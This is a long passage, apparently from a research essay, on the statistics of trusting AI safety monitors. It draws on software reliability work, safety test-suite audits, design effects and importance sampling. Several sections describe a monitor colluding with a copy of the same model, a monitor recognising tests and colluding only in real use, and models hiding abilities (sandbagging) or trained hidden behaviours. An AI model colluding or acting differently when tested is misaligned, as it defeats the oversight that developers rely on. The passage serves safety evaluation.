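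The calculation requires the programs to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random test cases, which differed between versions so that the test wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a 28th, thoroughly tested program.

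Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have failed together in about 127 cases. The excess was 100.5 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

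Some of the students had made the same mistake. Four, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. But Knight and Leveson reported in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that faults that looked unrelated also caused joint failures. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the programmers are kept apart, because some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other programs are more likely to fail on it too.

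Groups of three programs, deciding by majority, still failed about 17 times less often than single programs, in 0.004% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed more than 600 times less often than single programs. Critics argued that a stricter development process would have prevented the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had published no test of independence. They added that a NASA-led group had tested 20 programs written by a process close to the critics' own and had also rejected independence.

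A test with no joint failures also can't establish independence when failure rates are very low. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, independence predicts a joint failure roughly once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli note that if the true rate is once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would claim a joint failure rate about a thousand times too low.

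### Two copies of one model

Multiplying failure probabilities is even harder to justify for two copies of one AI model. The students at least wrote their programs separately, which gave some reason to assume independence. Two copies of a model aren't developed separately, and they share their weights and therefore their blind spots. Their failures may not always coincide, because a monitor has different instructions and reviews an action instead of choosing it.

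Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a red team has found that the monitor approves 1 in 1,000 harmful actions. Multiplying the two gives one successful harmful action per million tasks. This is correct if the monitor is as reliable when the agent turns harmful by itself as when the red team makes it act harmfully. But whatever turned the agent harmful, perhaps a flaw in its training or a document it read, could also affect the monitor, which had the same training and may read the same document. If it makes the monitor approve everything, 1 task in 1,000 ends in harm, a thousand times the calculated rate.

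Deliberate cooperation differs from a shared fault because it can depend on who the partner is. A program with a bug fails on the same inputs whatever program runs beside it, so a large enough random sample of inputs will reveal the bug. A colluding monitor could catch every harmful action by other models and every action scripted by a red team, and pass only those it attributes to a copy with the same aim. Testing the monitor alone would then give a pass rate of zero. Any estimate of joint failure that multiplies by this rate would also be zero, even though every real attempt by the copy would succeed.

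### Evidence from outside the trials

Some complex software has been extremely reliable, even though Butler and Finelli's testing times seem to leave no way to trust critical software before years of use. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. Engineers might reply that they have good reasons to trust a system before testing it, such as a simple design, a mathematical proof, or a record of success with the same methods. A trial then only has to add to that confidence.

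Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle but find that each kind of evidence justifies less confidence than engineers hope. A proof applies to a formal description of a system, which may not match the system. A record of success is usually short. If a method has produced *n* good systems out of *n*, and the observer started with a uniform prior, the chance that the next system is good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, provided that the new system resembles the old ones. Nobody has a convincing measure of resemblance for software. Certifiers of aircraft software nevertheless relied on good practice. Their guidelines set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could show that a system met one.

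Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that using good methods to prevent and remove faults is evidence that there may be no faults left, but shows little about how often a remaining fault would cause a failure.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, built a method on this idea. Their example is the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a plausible claim that it is free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be *perfect*, which here means that its design will never cause a critical failure, however long it operates. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the chance that the primary system fails when the reactor needs it, and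 *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that the secondary system is not perfect. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

Multiplying is valid here because *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the secondary system has a fault, not the rate at which it fails. An emergency difficult enough to defeat the primary system doesn't change whether the secondary system has a fault. To be safe, Littlewood and Rushby assume that a faulty secondary system fails every time the primary does.

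The assessor's doubts about the two systems may still have a common source, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives an example that allows 1 in 100,000 for common causes. If *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are both 1 in 1,000, the total is 1.1 in 100,000, about nine tenths of it from common causes. The allowance would have to be much larger for two copies of one model.

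A monitor is too complex to be perfect in every respect, and it will certainly miss some harmful actions by mistake. But it might be perfect in the narrower sense that it never colludes, so a developer can put some prior probability on a collusion rate of exactly zero.

### A bound for an observer who is fairly confident

At Sizewell, experts couldn't agree that the primary system would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, as the original plan required. A review of the whole plant showed that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because of the secondary system. Part of the argument seems to have been that anyone fairly confident in the stricter figure could treat the looser one as certain. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked out when such reasoning holds.

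Experts can rarely state a complete prior, but they may be able to state one point on it. Bishop and colleagues therefore look for the most pessimistic prior that fits what the expert has said. If an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands, the worst case puts the remaining 1% on a system that always fails, so the expected chance of failure is just over 1%. Fifty clean demands lower it to about 1 in 1,750, because a system that always fails would not have passed them. But no number of clean demands brings it below 1 in 2,000, since the worst case puts the other 99% exactly at that rate. To get any lower, the expert has to say something about lower rates, most simply that the system may have no fault.

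For collusion, let θ be the prior probability that the monitor never colludes, and suppose the developer will say nothing about the rate if it does. Call that rate *z*. A monitor that colludes at rate *z* gets through *n* trials cleanly with probability (1 − *z*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and one that never colludes shows no collusion in any trial. After *n* clean trials, the expected chance of collusion on the next is *z* times the probability that the monitor is of the colluding kind:

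$$E(z) = z\cdot\frac{(1-\theta)(1-z)^n}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-z)^n}$$

If *z* is high, the trials would almost certainly have exposed the monitor. If it is very low, the next trial carries little risk. The worst case lies between the two, and setting the derivative to zero shows that it satisfies

$$\frac{nz}{1-z} = 1+\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}(1-z)^n$$

Bishop and colleagues prove that spreading the developer's doubt over several rates can't give a worse result. When θ is high, the last term is small and *z* is close to 1/*n*. Since (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup> is about 0.37, the worst case is approximately

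$$E_{\max} \approx \frac{0.37}{n}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}$$

With 90% prior confidence and 3,000 clean trials, the exact equation gives a *z* of about 1 in 2,900. A monitor that colludes at that rate has a 35% chance of completing all 3,000 trials without colluding, so the probability that the monitor never colludes rises only from 90% to 96%. The expected chance of collusion on the next trial is 1.3 in 100,000. The table gives the same calculation for other priors.

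| Prior probability of no collusion | Worst-case chance of collusion on the next trial, after 3,000 clean trials | Probability of no collusion afterwards, in that worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 2,700 | 48% |
| 50% | 1 in 10,800 | 78% |
| 90% | 1 in 76,000 | 96% |
| 99% | 1 in 810,000 | 99.6% |

The uniform prior gave 1 in 3,000 from the same trials, so 90% prior confidence improves the result 25-fold. With the uniform prior, the developer would need about 73,000 more clean trials to reach the same figure. Without any trials, the worst case for the 90% prior would be a 10% chance of collusion. The trials mainly rule out high rates, and they do so under any reasonable prior. Below about 1 in 3,000, the result depends on what the developer believed beforehand. Going from 90% to 99% prior confidence helps about as much as running eleven times as many trials, and the developer can claim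 99% without running any more.

The prior also changes the forecast over more attempts. Under the uniform prior, the chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000 attempts was 50%. With 90% prior confidence, the chance of any collusion over those attempts is at most 2.6%.

### What could justify 90% for collusion

By the rule for track records, eight earlier monitors that never colluded would justify 90% confidence in a new, comparable one. But years without known collusion are weaker evidence than years without a crash, because investigators notice when an aircraft crashes, while a monitor that approves a copy's harmful action may leave no sign that anything went wrong. It is also unclear which monitors are comparable, since collusion rates in the experiment with paired agents varied widely between models under the same rules.

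The other kinds of evidence that Littlewood and Strigini discuss help even less. Large AI models aren't simple, and a proof would need a formal definition of collusion in terms of a model's weights, which nobody has. Probes of the model's internal activity could help a little. Suppose a probe detected 45% of colluding monitors with a 1% false-alarm rate, as the improved probe did with committee discussions. If it raised no alarm, 90% confidence that a monitor doesn't collude would rise to 94%.

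Evidence about causes seems more promising. In Cahyono's tests, collusion depended on reward and memory. A developer who gives the monitor no reward for its verdicts and no memory of earlier cases removes the known causes of that kind of collusion, and can reasonably be more confident that it won't occur. These measures don't remove an aim that both copies acquired in training.

Doubts about the trials themselves matter even more. In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini write that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, so confidence now depends more on whether the test equipment and the judge are trustworthy. Their original paper suggests handling a doubtful assumption cautiously, by estimating the probability that it is false and assuming that the system fails whenever it is.

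The same reasoning greatly changes the result for a monitor. Suppose the developer's 10% doubt includes a 1% chance that the monitor recognises every trial as a test, behaves well in all of them and always colludes in real use. Such a monitor would pass every trial, so clean trials can't lower the probability that the developer has one. After 3,000 clean trials, or 3 million, the chance that the next real attempt succeeds through collusion could still be about 1 in 90, instead of 1 in 76,000. To improve on that, the developer needs evidence that the monitor can't tell a trial from real use.

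## Eight safety test suites audited in 2026

How far a test should shift a developer's confidence can be calculated, even if people disagree about how confident the developer should be beforehand. Kaur does this calculation for public suites of test prompts, which AI companies use to measure how often a language model gives harmful answers. A suite works like a red team that makes the same few hundred attempts on every model. The calculation also applies to a monitor if we count the actions it passes instead of harmful answers.

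### How far a clean result shifts belief

Kaur compares two hypotheses: a system fails either at an elevated rate *p*<sub>u</sub> or at a lower, acceptable rate *p*<sub>s</sub>. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one. For *n* clean trials it is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

By Bayes' theorem, an observer multiplies the odds that the system has the elevated rate by Λ<sub>0</sub>. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten.

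Suppose the developer with 300 clean trials has a monitor whose pass rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and that the two rates were equally likely before the trials. A monitor with a 1% pass rate would catch all 300 attempts 4.9% of the time, and one with a 0.5% pass rate would do so 22% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.22, which leaves an 18% chance that the rate is 1%. Yet the same trials give an upper confidence bound of 0.99%, which many readers would take to mean that a 1% rate was almost impossible.

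Setting the ratio to a target τ and taking logarithms gives the number of clean trials needed:

$$n=\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u-p_s}$$

The number of clean trials needed depends on the gap between the two failure rates being compared. Cutting the odds of the higher rate to a tenth takes 458 clean trials if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 255 if they are 1% and 0.1%, and 230 if 1% is compared with a monitor that never fails. Clean results are also weaker evidence when failures are rarer. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean trials multiply the odds by 0.77, a fall of less than a quarter.

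Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure and concludes that the clean result is the stronger evidence when failures are common. When a 1% failure rate is tested against 0.5% over 520 trials, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure on a logarithmic scale. Both results favor the lower rate, because a system with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 trials. Kaur notes that one failure counts against the system only if the elevated rate is below 0.27%. A clean result outweighs such a failure only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, the failure is stronger evidence.

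One confirmed case is enough to show that a monitor can collude. Finding no cases is almost no evidence that it can't, because a monitor that colludes very rarely would probably produce the same result.

### What mistakes cost

How low the ratio must be depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *L* be the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and *O*<sub>0</sub> the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. Deployment has the lower expected cost once those odds have fallen to 1/*L*, so the test has to achieve

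$$\Lambda_0\le\frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

In Kaur's example, an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the system is initially as likely to have the elevated rate as the acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio must be 0.01. If the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials for an elevated rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. For the 1% rate, a developer who starts out 90% confident that the system is acceptable needs 478 trials instead of 915.

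The number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of how much worse an unsafe deployment is than a delay. If an unsafe deployment is 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the number rises from 915 to 1,829, about the same increase as from halving both rates. Severe harms therefore need large tests mainly because the tolerable rate is so low.

The example treats a 1% pass rate as 100 times as bad as a delay but a 0.5% rate as acceptable, which is hard to justify when the second rate would be half as bad as the first. A developer might instead set the acceptable rate at 0.01%, which reduces the number of trials from 915 to 463. But a monitor with a pass rate of 0.2%, twenty times the acceptable rate, would still have a 40% chance of getting through 463 trials cleanly. Comparing two rates does not protect against the rates between them, so the developer should also report the upper confidence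 bound.

### Bounding a rate, shifting belief and comparing models

Showing that a new monitor is better than the old one takes far more trials than bounding the pass rate of either. The table gives the number of trials needed for each kind of claim. The last column assumes a test with an 80% chance of detecting that one version fails half as often as the other, and a 5% chance of reporting an improvement when there is none. Kaur gives the first entry in that column, and the other two come from the same formula.

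| Elevated rate | Clean trials to bound the rate at 95% confidence | Clean trials to make the odds ten times lower, against half the rate | Trials of each version to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | 3,679 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | about 37,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | about 371,000 |

Comparing two versions takes many trials because both failure counts vary by chance. In 520 trials, a version with a 1% failure rate fails 5.2 times on average, and one with a 0.5% rate fails 2.6 times. Chance typically moves each count by about two, so the better version will often look no better. Kaur calculates that AdvBench, a widely used suite of 520 prompts, would detect such an improvement only 22.6% of the time.

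### The suites and their sizes

The audit examines how often a model that gives harmful answers at a given rate would get through each suite without giving one. Kaur calls this the *false-certification probability* and wants it below 5%. The table shows this probability for the five suites whose sizes Kaur states.

| Suite | Prompts | Harm rate 1 in 100 | Harm rate 1 in 1,000 | Harm rate 1 in 10,000 |
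|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

Seven of the eight suites meet the 5% standard at a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none meets it at 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 10,000, a suite would need 29,956 prompts to meet the standard, 14 times as many as SafetyBench has and 58 times as many as AdvBench has.

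Even a perfect score on XSTest or SafetyBench would set no upper limit on how often a model gives harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that measure how often a model refuses without good reason, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight suites in support of the same kind of claim. The other three suites in the table have at most 520 prompts each.

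Kaur concludes that public suites are adequate for common harms and that nobody should ask for larger suites for very rare ones. If 100,000 independent trials are the most anyone can run, a result with no failures can't halve the odds of an elevated rate relative to a rate half as high when the elevated rate is below 1.4 in 100,000. For a red team that can run 3,000 trials of a monitor, the corresponding limit is about 1 in 2,200. For rates below that limit, most of the developer's confidence has to come from other evidence.

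A stricter judge can move a harm out of the impossible range by counting borderline answers, which are more common. A red team could likewise count minor lapses, such as when a monitor detects a harmful action but understates it. But counting minor lapses improves the claim about serious failures only if the developer knows how many minor lapses occur for each serious one.

### Campaigns and repeated templates

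All these formulas raise a probability to the power *n*, so they apply only when the trials are independent. Attempts within a campaign aren't independent, and a red team can repeat only the whole campaign under the same conditions, so each campaign counts as one trial.

If a red team runs 20 campaigns of 50 attempts and the monitor catches every attempt, treating these as 1,000 independent attempts would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance that an attempt succeeds. The correct count is 20 trials, one per campaign, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the chance that a whole campaign succeeds. That bound may be the wrong quantity for a developer who withdraws an agent after the first catch, because an agent caught on its first attempt never gets a second. For that developer, the relevant trials are the 20 opening attempts.

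Prompts that share a template aren't independent either. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1965 book by Leslie Kish. It is the variance of an estimate from clustered data divided by the variance from the same number of independent observations. With *m* trials per template,

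$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

Here ρ is the share of total variance that lies between templates. If ρ is 0, every trial counts in full, and if ρ is 1, each template counts as a single trial.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), which measures how often language models name individuals, shows how large the correction can be. It has 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt, with a ρ of 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90. The answers therefore carry as much information as 407 independent ones.

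Suppose a monitor passes all 300 trials, which come from 30 templates with 10 versions each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the effective number of trials is 158, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.99% to 1.9%. An ordinary confidence interval would widen only by the square root of the design effect, or 38%, but the zero-failure bound almost doubles because it is roughly proportional to 1/*n*.

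The simple correction is only an approximation, because the design effect describes a variance, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model, which draws each template's pass rate from a beta distribution. In the example, this model gives a bound of 1.4%. If some templates never get past the monitor and all the others share one pass rate, the bound is 1.5% for the same ρ. The simple correction is too cautious in both cases, and ρ alone doesn't determine the bound.

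If no trial fails, the data contain no information about ρ. The clustered standard errors that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for language models are also zero in that case, since every score equals the average. The developer has to get ρ from another source, perhaps an earlier monitor that failed more often, or assume a high value. Such estimates are unreliable when there are few templates. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that tests with 11 to 20 clusters have real error rates of 8–12% instead of 5%.

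Published results rarely include enough detail for any of these corrections. Kaur reviewed nine documents from AI companies and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. It comes from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, where 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't calculate the harm rate for individual responses, which are what users receive.

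### Success against safe and unsafe systems

A test measures how often a particular procedure finds failures in a system, and a better procedure finds more failures in the same system. Kaur therefore replaces the two failure rates with two *elicitation rates*: *q*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that the procedure finds a failure in an unsafe system, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. The second is rarely zero. An acceptable monitor still makes honest mistakes, and a determined campaign may find one. The likelihood ratio of *n* clean trials becomes

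$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

The table shows how many times lower a clean result makes the odds that the system is unsafe. Kaur chose the rates for illustration.

| *q*<sub>1</sub>, unsafe system | *q*<sub>0</sub>, acceptable system | After one clean campaign | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 times | 59,049 times |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 times | 7.6 times |
| 90% | 90% | no change | no change |

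All three procedures have the same success rate against unsafe systems, but the last provides no evidence. Knowing that a red team beats nine monitors in ten therefore does little to help us interpret its failure to beat the next one. However, a procedure that distinguishes well between safe and unsafe systems is extremely efficient. One clean campaign with the rates in the first row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

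*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that bid in a market. The agents can coordinate the unexplained part of their bids while each agent's own bids look exactly like those of an honest competitor. Any test that examines one agent's history then flags colluders and honest agents at the same rate, and only a comparison between agents can reveal the coordination. Across twenty language models, the study found a correlation of 0.053 between the unexplained bids of two copies of the same model, and almost none (0.0001) between different models. The correlation between copies is far too weak to amount to a conspiracy, but it is a reason to test the monitor together with the agent it will watch.

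An exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows the harm a high *q*<sub>0</sub> can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which deliberately hid their abilities in tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to look suspicious. A second team spent 160 hours examining the models without retraining them. It caught one of the two that hid their abilities and accused all three harmless models. Anyone who looked only at the guilty models would credit the team with a 50% detection rate, although its accusations were no use for telling them from the harmless ones. Taylor and colleagues rightly decline to estimate rates from so few models.

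### A positive control for collusion

Measuring *q*<sub>1</sub> requires a *positive control*, a system known to have the fault. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such systems but rarely report how often their tests catch them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection so far, with 56 versions of one language model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to deny it. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times, making ten guesses each time. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of examinations with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Because all 56 versions have a hidden behaviour, the collection can't be used to measure how often the investigator would accuse an innocent model. Even if it never did, it would take six independent clean audits at the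 lower rate, or three at the higher one, to make the odds that a model has a hidden behaviour ten times lower.

The way the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of examinations of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of the hardest. Success also varied by behaviour. With conversation alone, the investigator found one behaviour in 60 of 64 examinations, but found another in only 1 of 16 for one version of the model. Repeating an audit hardly helps against a behaviour that the method nearly always misses, so multiplying the average rate across repeated audits would exaggerate the evidence.

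A control for collusion has to be a monitor that recognises harmful actions and passes them anyway. Taylor and colleagues, facing a similar problem, counted a model as hiding an ability only if it did at least 10 percentage points better when given a password. To rule out that the control is simply a bad monitor, its builder could likewise show that it catches the same actions when it has no reason to collude.

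Measuring *q*<sub>0</sub> requires an honest counterpart. Mohsin and Rahman say of their probes that a difference between two groups can be attributed to collusion only if the groups differ in nothing else, apart from what the agents write as a result. They found no single comparison that meets this condition, so they draw conclusions only where several agree. For a monitor trained to collude, a reasonable counterpart is a copy with the same amount of unrelated training and a similar rate of honest misses.

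Strong positive controls already exist. Rivera and colleagues trained monitors that approved 94–100% of the bad items for four of five kinds of misbehaviour, while the untrained models missed 0–16% of the bad items for most kinds. A test that failed to expose such a monitor would be useless, but a test that exposes it may still miss a monitor that colludes once in a thousand cases. The control should therefore collude about as rarely as the monitor the developer is worried about, and hide it about as well.

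Both elicitation rates also need a margin of error. Suppose 27 of 30 campaigns succeed against the colluding control and 3 of 30 against the honest one. The estimated rates are 90% and 10%, so a clean campaign against the real monitor seems to make the odds of collusion nine times lower. At the less favourable 95% limits, *q*<sub>1</sub> is 76% and *q*<sub>0</sub> is 24%, and a clean campaign makes the odds only 3.2 times lower. Two clean campaigns would then make them ten times lower, provided the controls resemble the real monitor.

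Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 lacked most of these numbers. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes Anthropic's account of several small tests in which a model acting as a monitor might have an incentive to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, though it relied largely on another Claude model as the judge. METR expected the model to recognise such scenarios as artificial and considered the results uninformative without further study. It also objected that Anthropic had never specified how much misbehaviour would contradict its conclusion. Without that figure, the likelihood ratio is undefined because there is no second hypothesis to compare.

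### Assumed rates and adaptive testing

Kaur took the audit's failure rates from a few published estimates, and warns that the exact percentages depend on them. An upper confidence bound needs no assumed rate, and the false-certification table is correct for any rate the reader assumes. But the likelihood ratio depends heavily on the two rates, so a developer who chooses them after seeing the result can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Developers should therefore state both rates in the test plan.

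The audit is also weaker on whether the suites resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers should differ from them. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison can't show whether the suites resemble real attacks. No large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

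The biggest open question is whether adaptive testing, which learns from near misses, might find rare failures in far fewer attempts than independent trials. Sheshadri and colleagues give some reason to think so. One of their hidden behaviours appeared only with users who worked at a particular company. The investigator rarely found it through conversation alone, but with a suitable tool found it in 15 of 16 examinations of one version. However, that behaviour was planted through training, which may have left traces that a naturally acquired behaviour would not.

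Kaur accepts that adaptive methods could extend what testing can show, but suspects that they won't help against a model that recognises a test and uses one strategy throughout. This concern seems to apply more to deliberate collusion than to mistakes, because a monitor that colludes on purpose may behave perfectly until it does so. A monitor that misses harmful actions by mistake probably comes close to missing many more, and an adaptive tester can use those close calls to look for further failures.

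## Estimating rare failures in open models with fewer samples

An adaptive tester needs fewer trials because they choose better attempts. A developer who has a model's weights can also reduce the number of trials by changing the model so that it fails often, then using those failures to calculate how often the original would have produced them. Most of the evidence for this method comes from language models that answer harmful requests, which resembles a monitor judging one action at a time. The method is much harder to apply to an agent and a monitor that work together for hours.

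### Harmful answers after thousands of refusals

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random according to the probabilities it computes. It can therefore refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in five openly available models. They sent each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, undisguised, to every model 10,000 times and used another model to judge the answers. For comparison, they also recorded one answer per request with the model always choosing the most probable token.

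| Model | Requests answered harmfully, single answer | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

When sampled once per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered about 308 of the 313 requests safely. With repeated sampling, it gave a harmful answer to about 227 of those 308. Small tests can also rank models in the wrong order. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more.

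Some of these harmful answers may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often. If false alarms were equally likely for every request, they could affect at most about 1 in 50,000 of that model's answers.

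The experiment took 3.13 million answers per model. Angell and colleagues therefore looked for a way to get the same rates from fewer.

### Importance sampling

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the real model gives the answer *x*, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if that answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The rate of harmful answers is the total probability of all the harmful ones:

$$\mu=\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)$$

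Now take a second model, the *proposal*, which gives the answer *x* with probability *q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) changes nothing:

$$\mu=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

The right-hand side is the average of *h*(*x*) *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over answers from the proposal. The developer can therefore draw *n* answers from the proposal and compute

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,h(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

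This method is called *importance sampling*, and the ratio *w* is the *importance weight* of an answer, which is unrelated to the weights inside a model. To find *p*(*x*), the developer feeds the proposal's answer to the real model and multiplies the probabilities that model assigns to each successive token. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer the real model can.

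Suppose the real model can respond to a request with a refusal, harmful answer A or harmful answer B. It answers harmfully 1 time in 1,000, while a less safe version does so half the time.

| Answer | Real model | Less safe model | Importance weight | Expected number in 100 samples | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.9% | 50% | not needed | 50 | 0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.02% | 30% | 1/1,500 | 30 | 0.02 |
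| Harmful answer B | 0.08% | 20% | 1/250 | 20 | 0.08 |

The weights of the harmful answers add up to 0.10, and dividing by the 100 samples gives 0.001, the correct rate. The numbers of A and B vary by chance, so a single estimate is typically off by about 15%. If we sampled 100 answers from the real model instead, we would see no harmful answers 90% of the time, and we would need about 43,000 samples to get the error down to 15%.

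The best possible proposal would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the real model. Every importance weight would then equal the failure rate μ, so a single sample would give the exact rate. Nobody can build that proposal without already knowing μ, but we can aim for a model that fails often and in the same ways as the original.

### A less safe version of the same model

Angell and colleagues made their proposal models by weakening the internal activity that accompanies refusal. Weakening it more produces more harmful answers but also makes the proposal less like the original model, so the importance weights vary more. They used two adjustments to keep the models close. One mixes the original's token probabilities into the proposal's. The other has the proposal write only the opening of an answer and the original write the rest. This probably works because a model that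 has begun to comply tends to continue. They chose the settings on a tenth of the requests and then used them for all requests.

The method matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate rates around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which the researchers tested with 20 prompts each on two models. It saved more samples when the behavior was rarer.

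This reduction in samples applies to models that answer a single message without reasoning first, and the method needs access to their weights. The comparison left out every request that had produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so it excludes the rarest failures. For the rarest that remained, brute-force sampling is a poor standard because its estimates are imprecise. One harmful answer in 10,000 samples is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

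Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests, and the estimated rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. They then checked 100 requests by drawing 100 samples per wording from Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave at least one harmful answer for 11% of the requests in their original wording, and for 61% when each request used the rewording with the highest estimated rate. A developer who precisely measured how often a monitor approves one description of a harmful action would still know little about how often it approves other descriptions of that action. The test would have to vary both the descriptions and the actions. Forecasts of the worst case among new requests start from many such estimates.

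Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already studied a simpler version of the problem. They used tiny models of one to four layers and asked how often a random input makes a chosen token the most probable next one. They measured the true rates, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then tested how well different methods could estimate those rates with 65,536 runs of the model each, usually too few for ordinary sampling to find a single case. Importance sampling, which favors inputs likely to produce the token, gave the best estimates.

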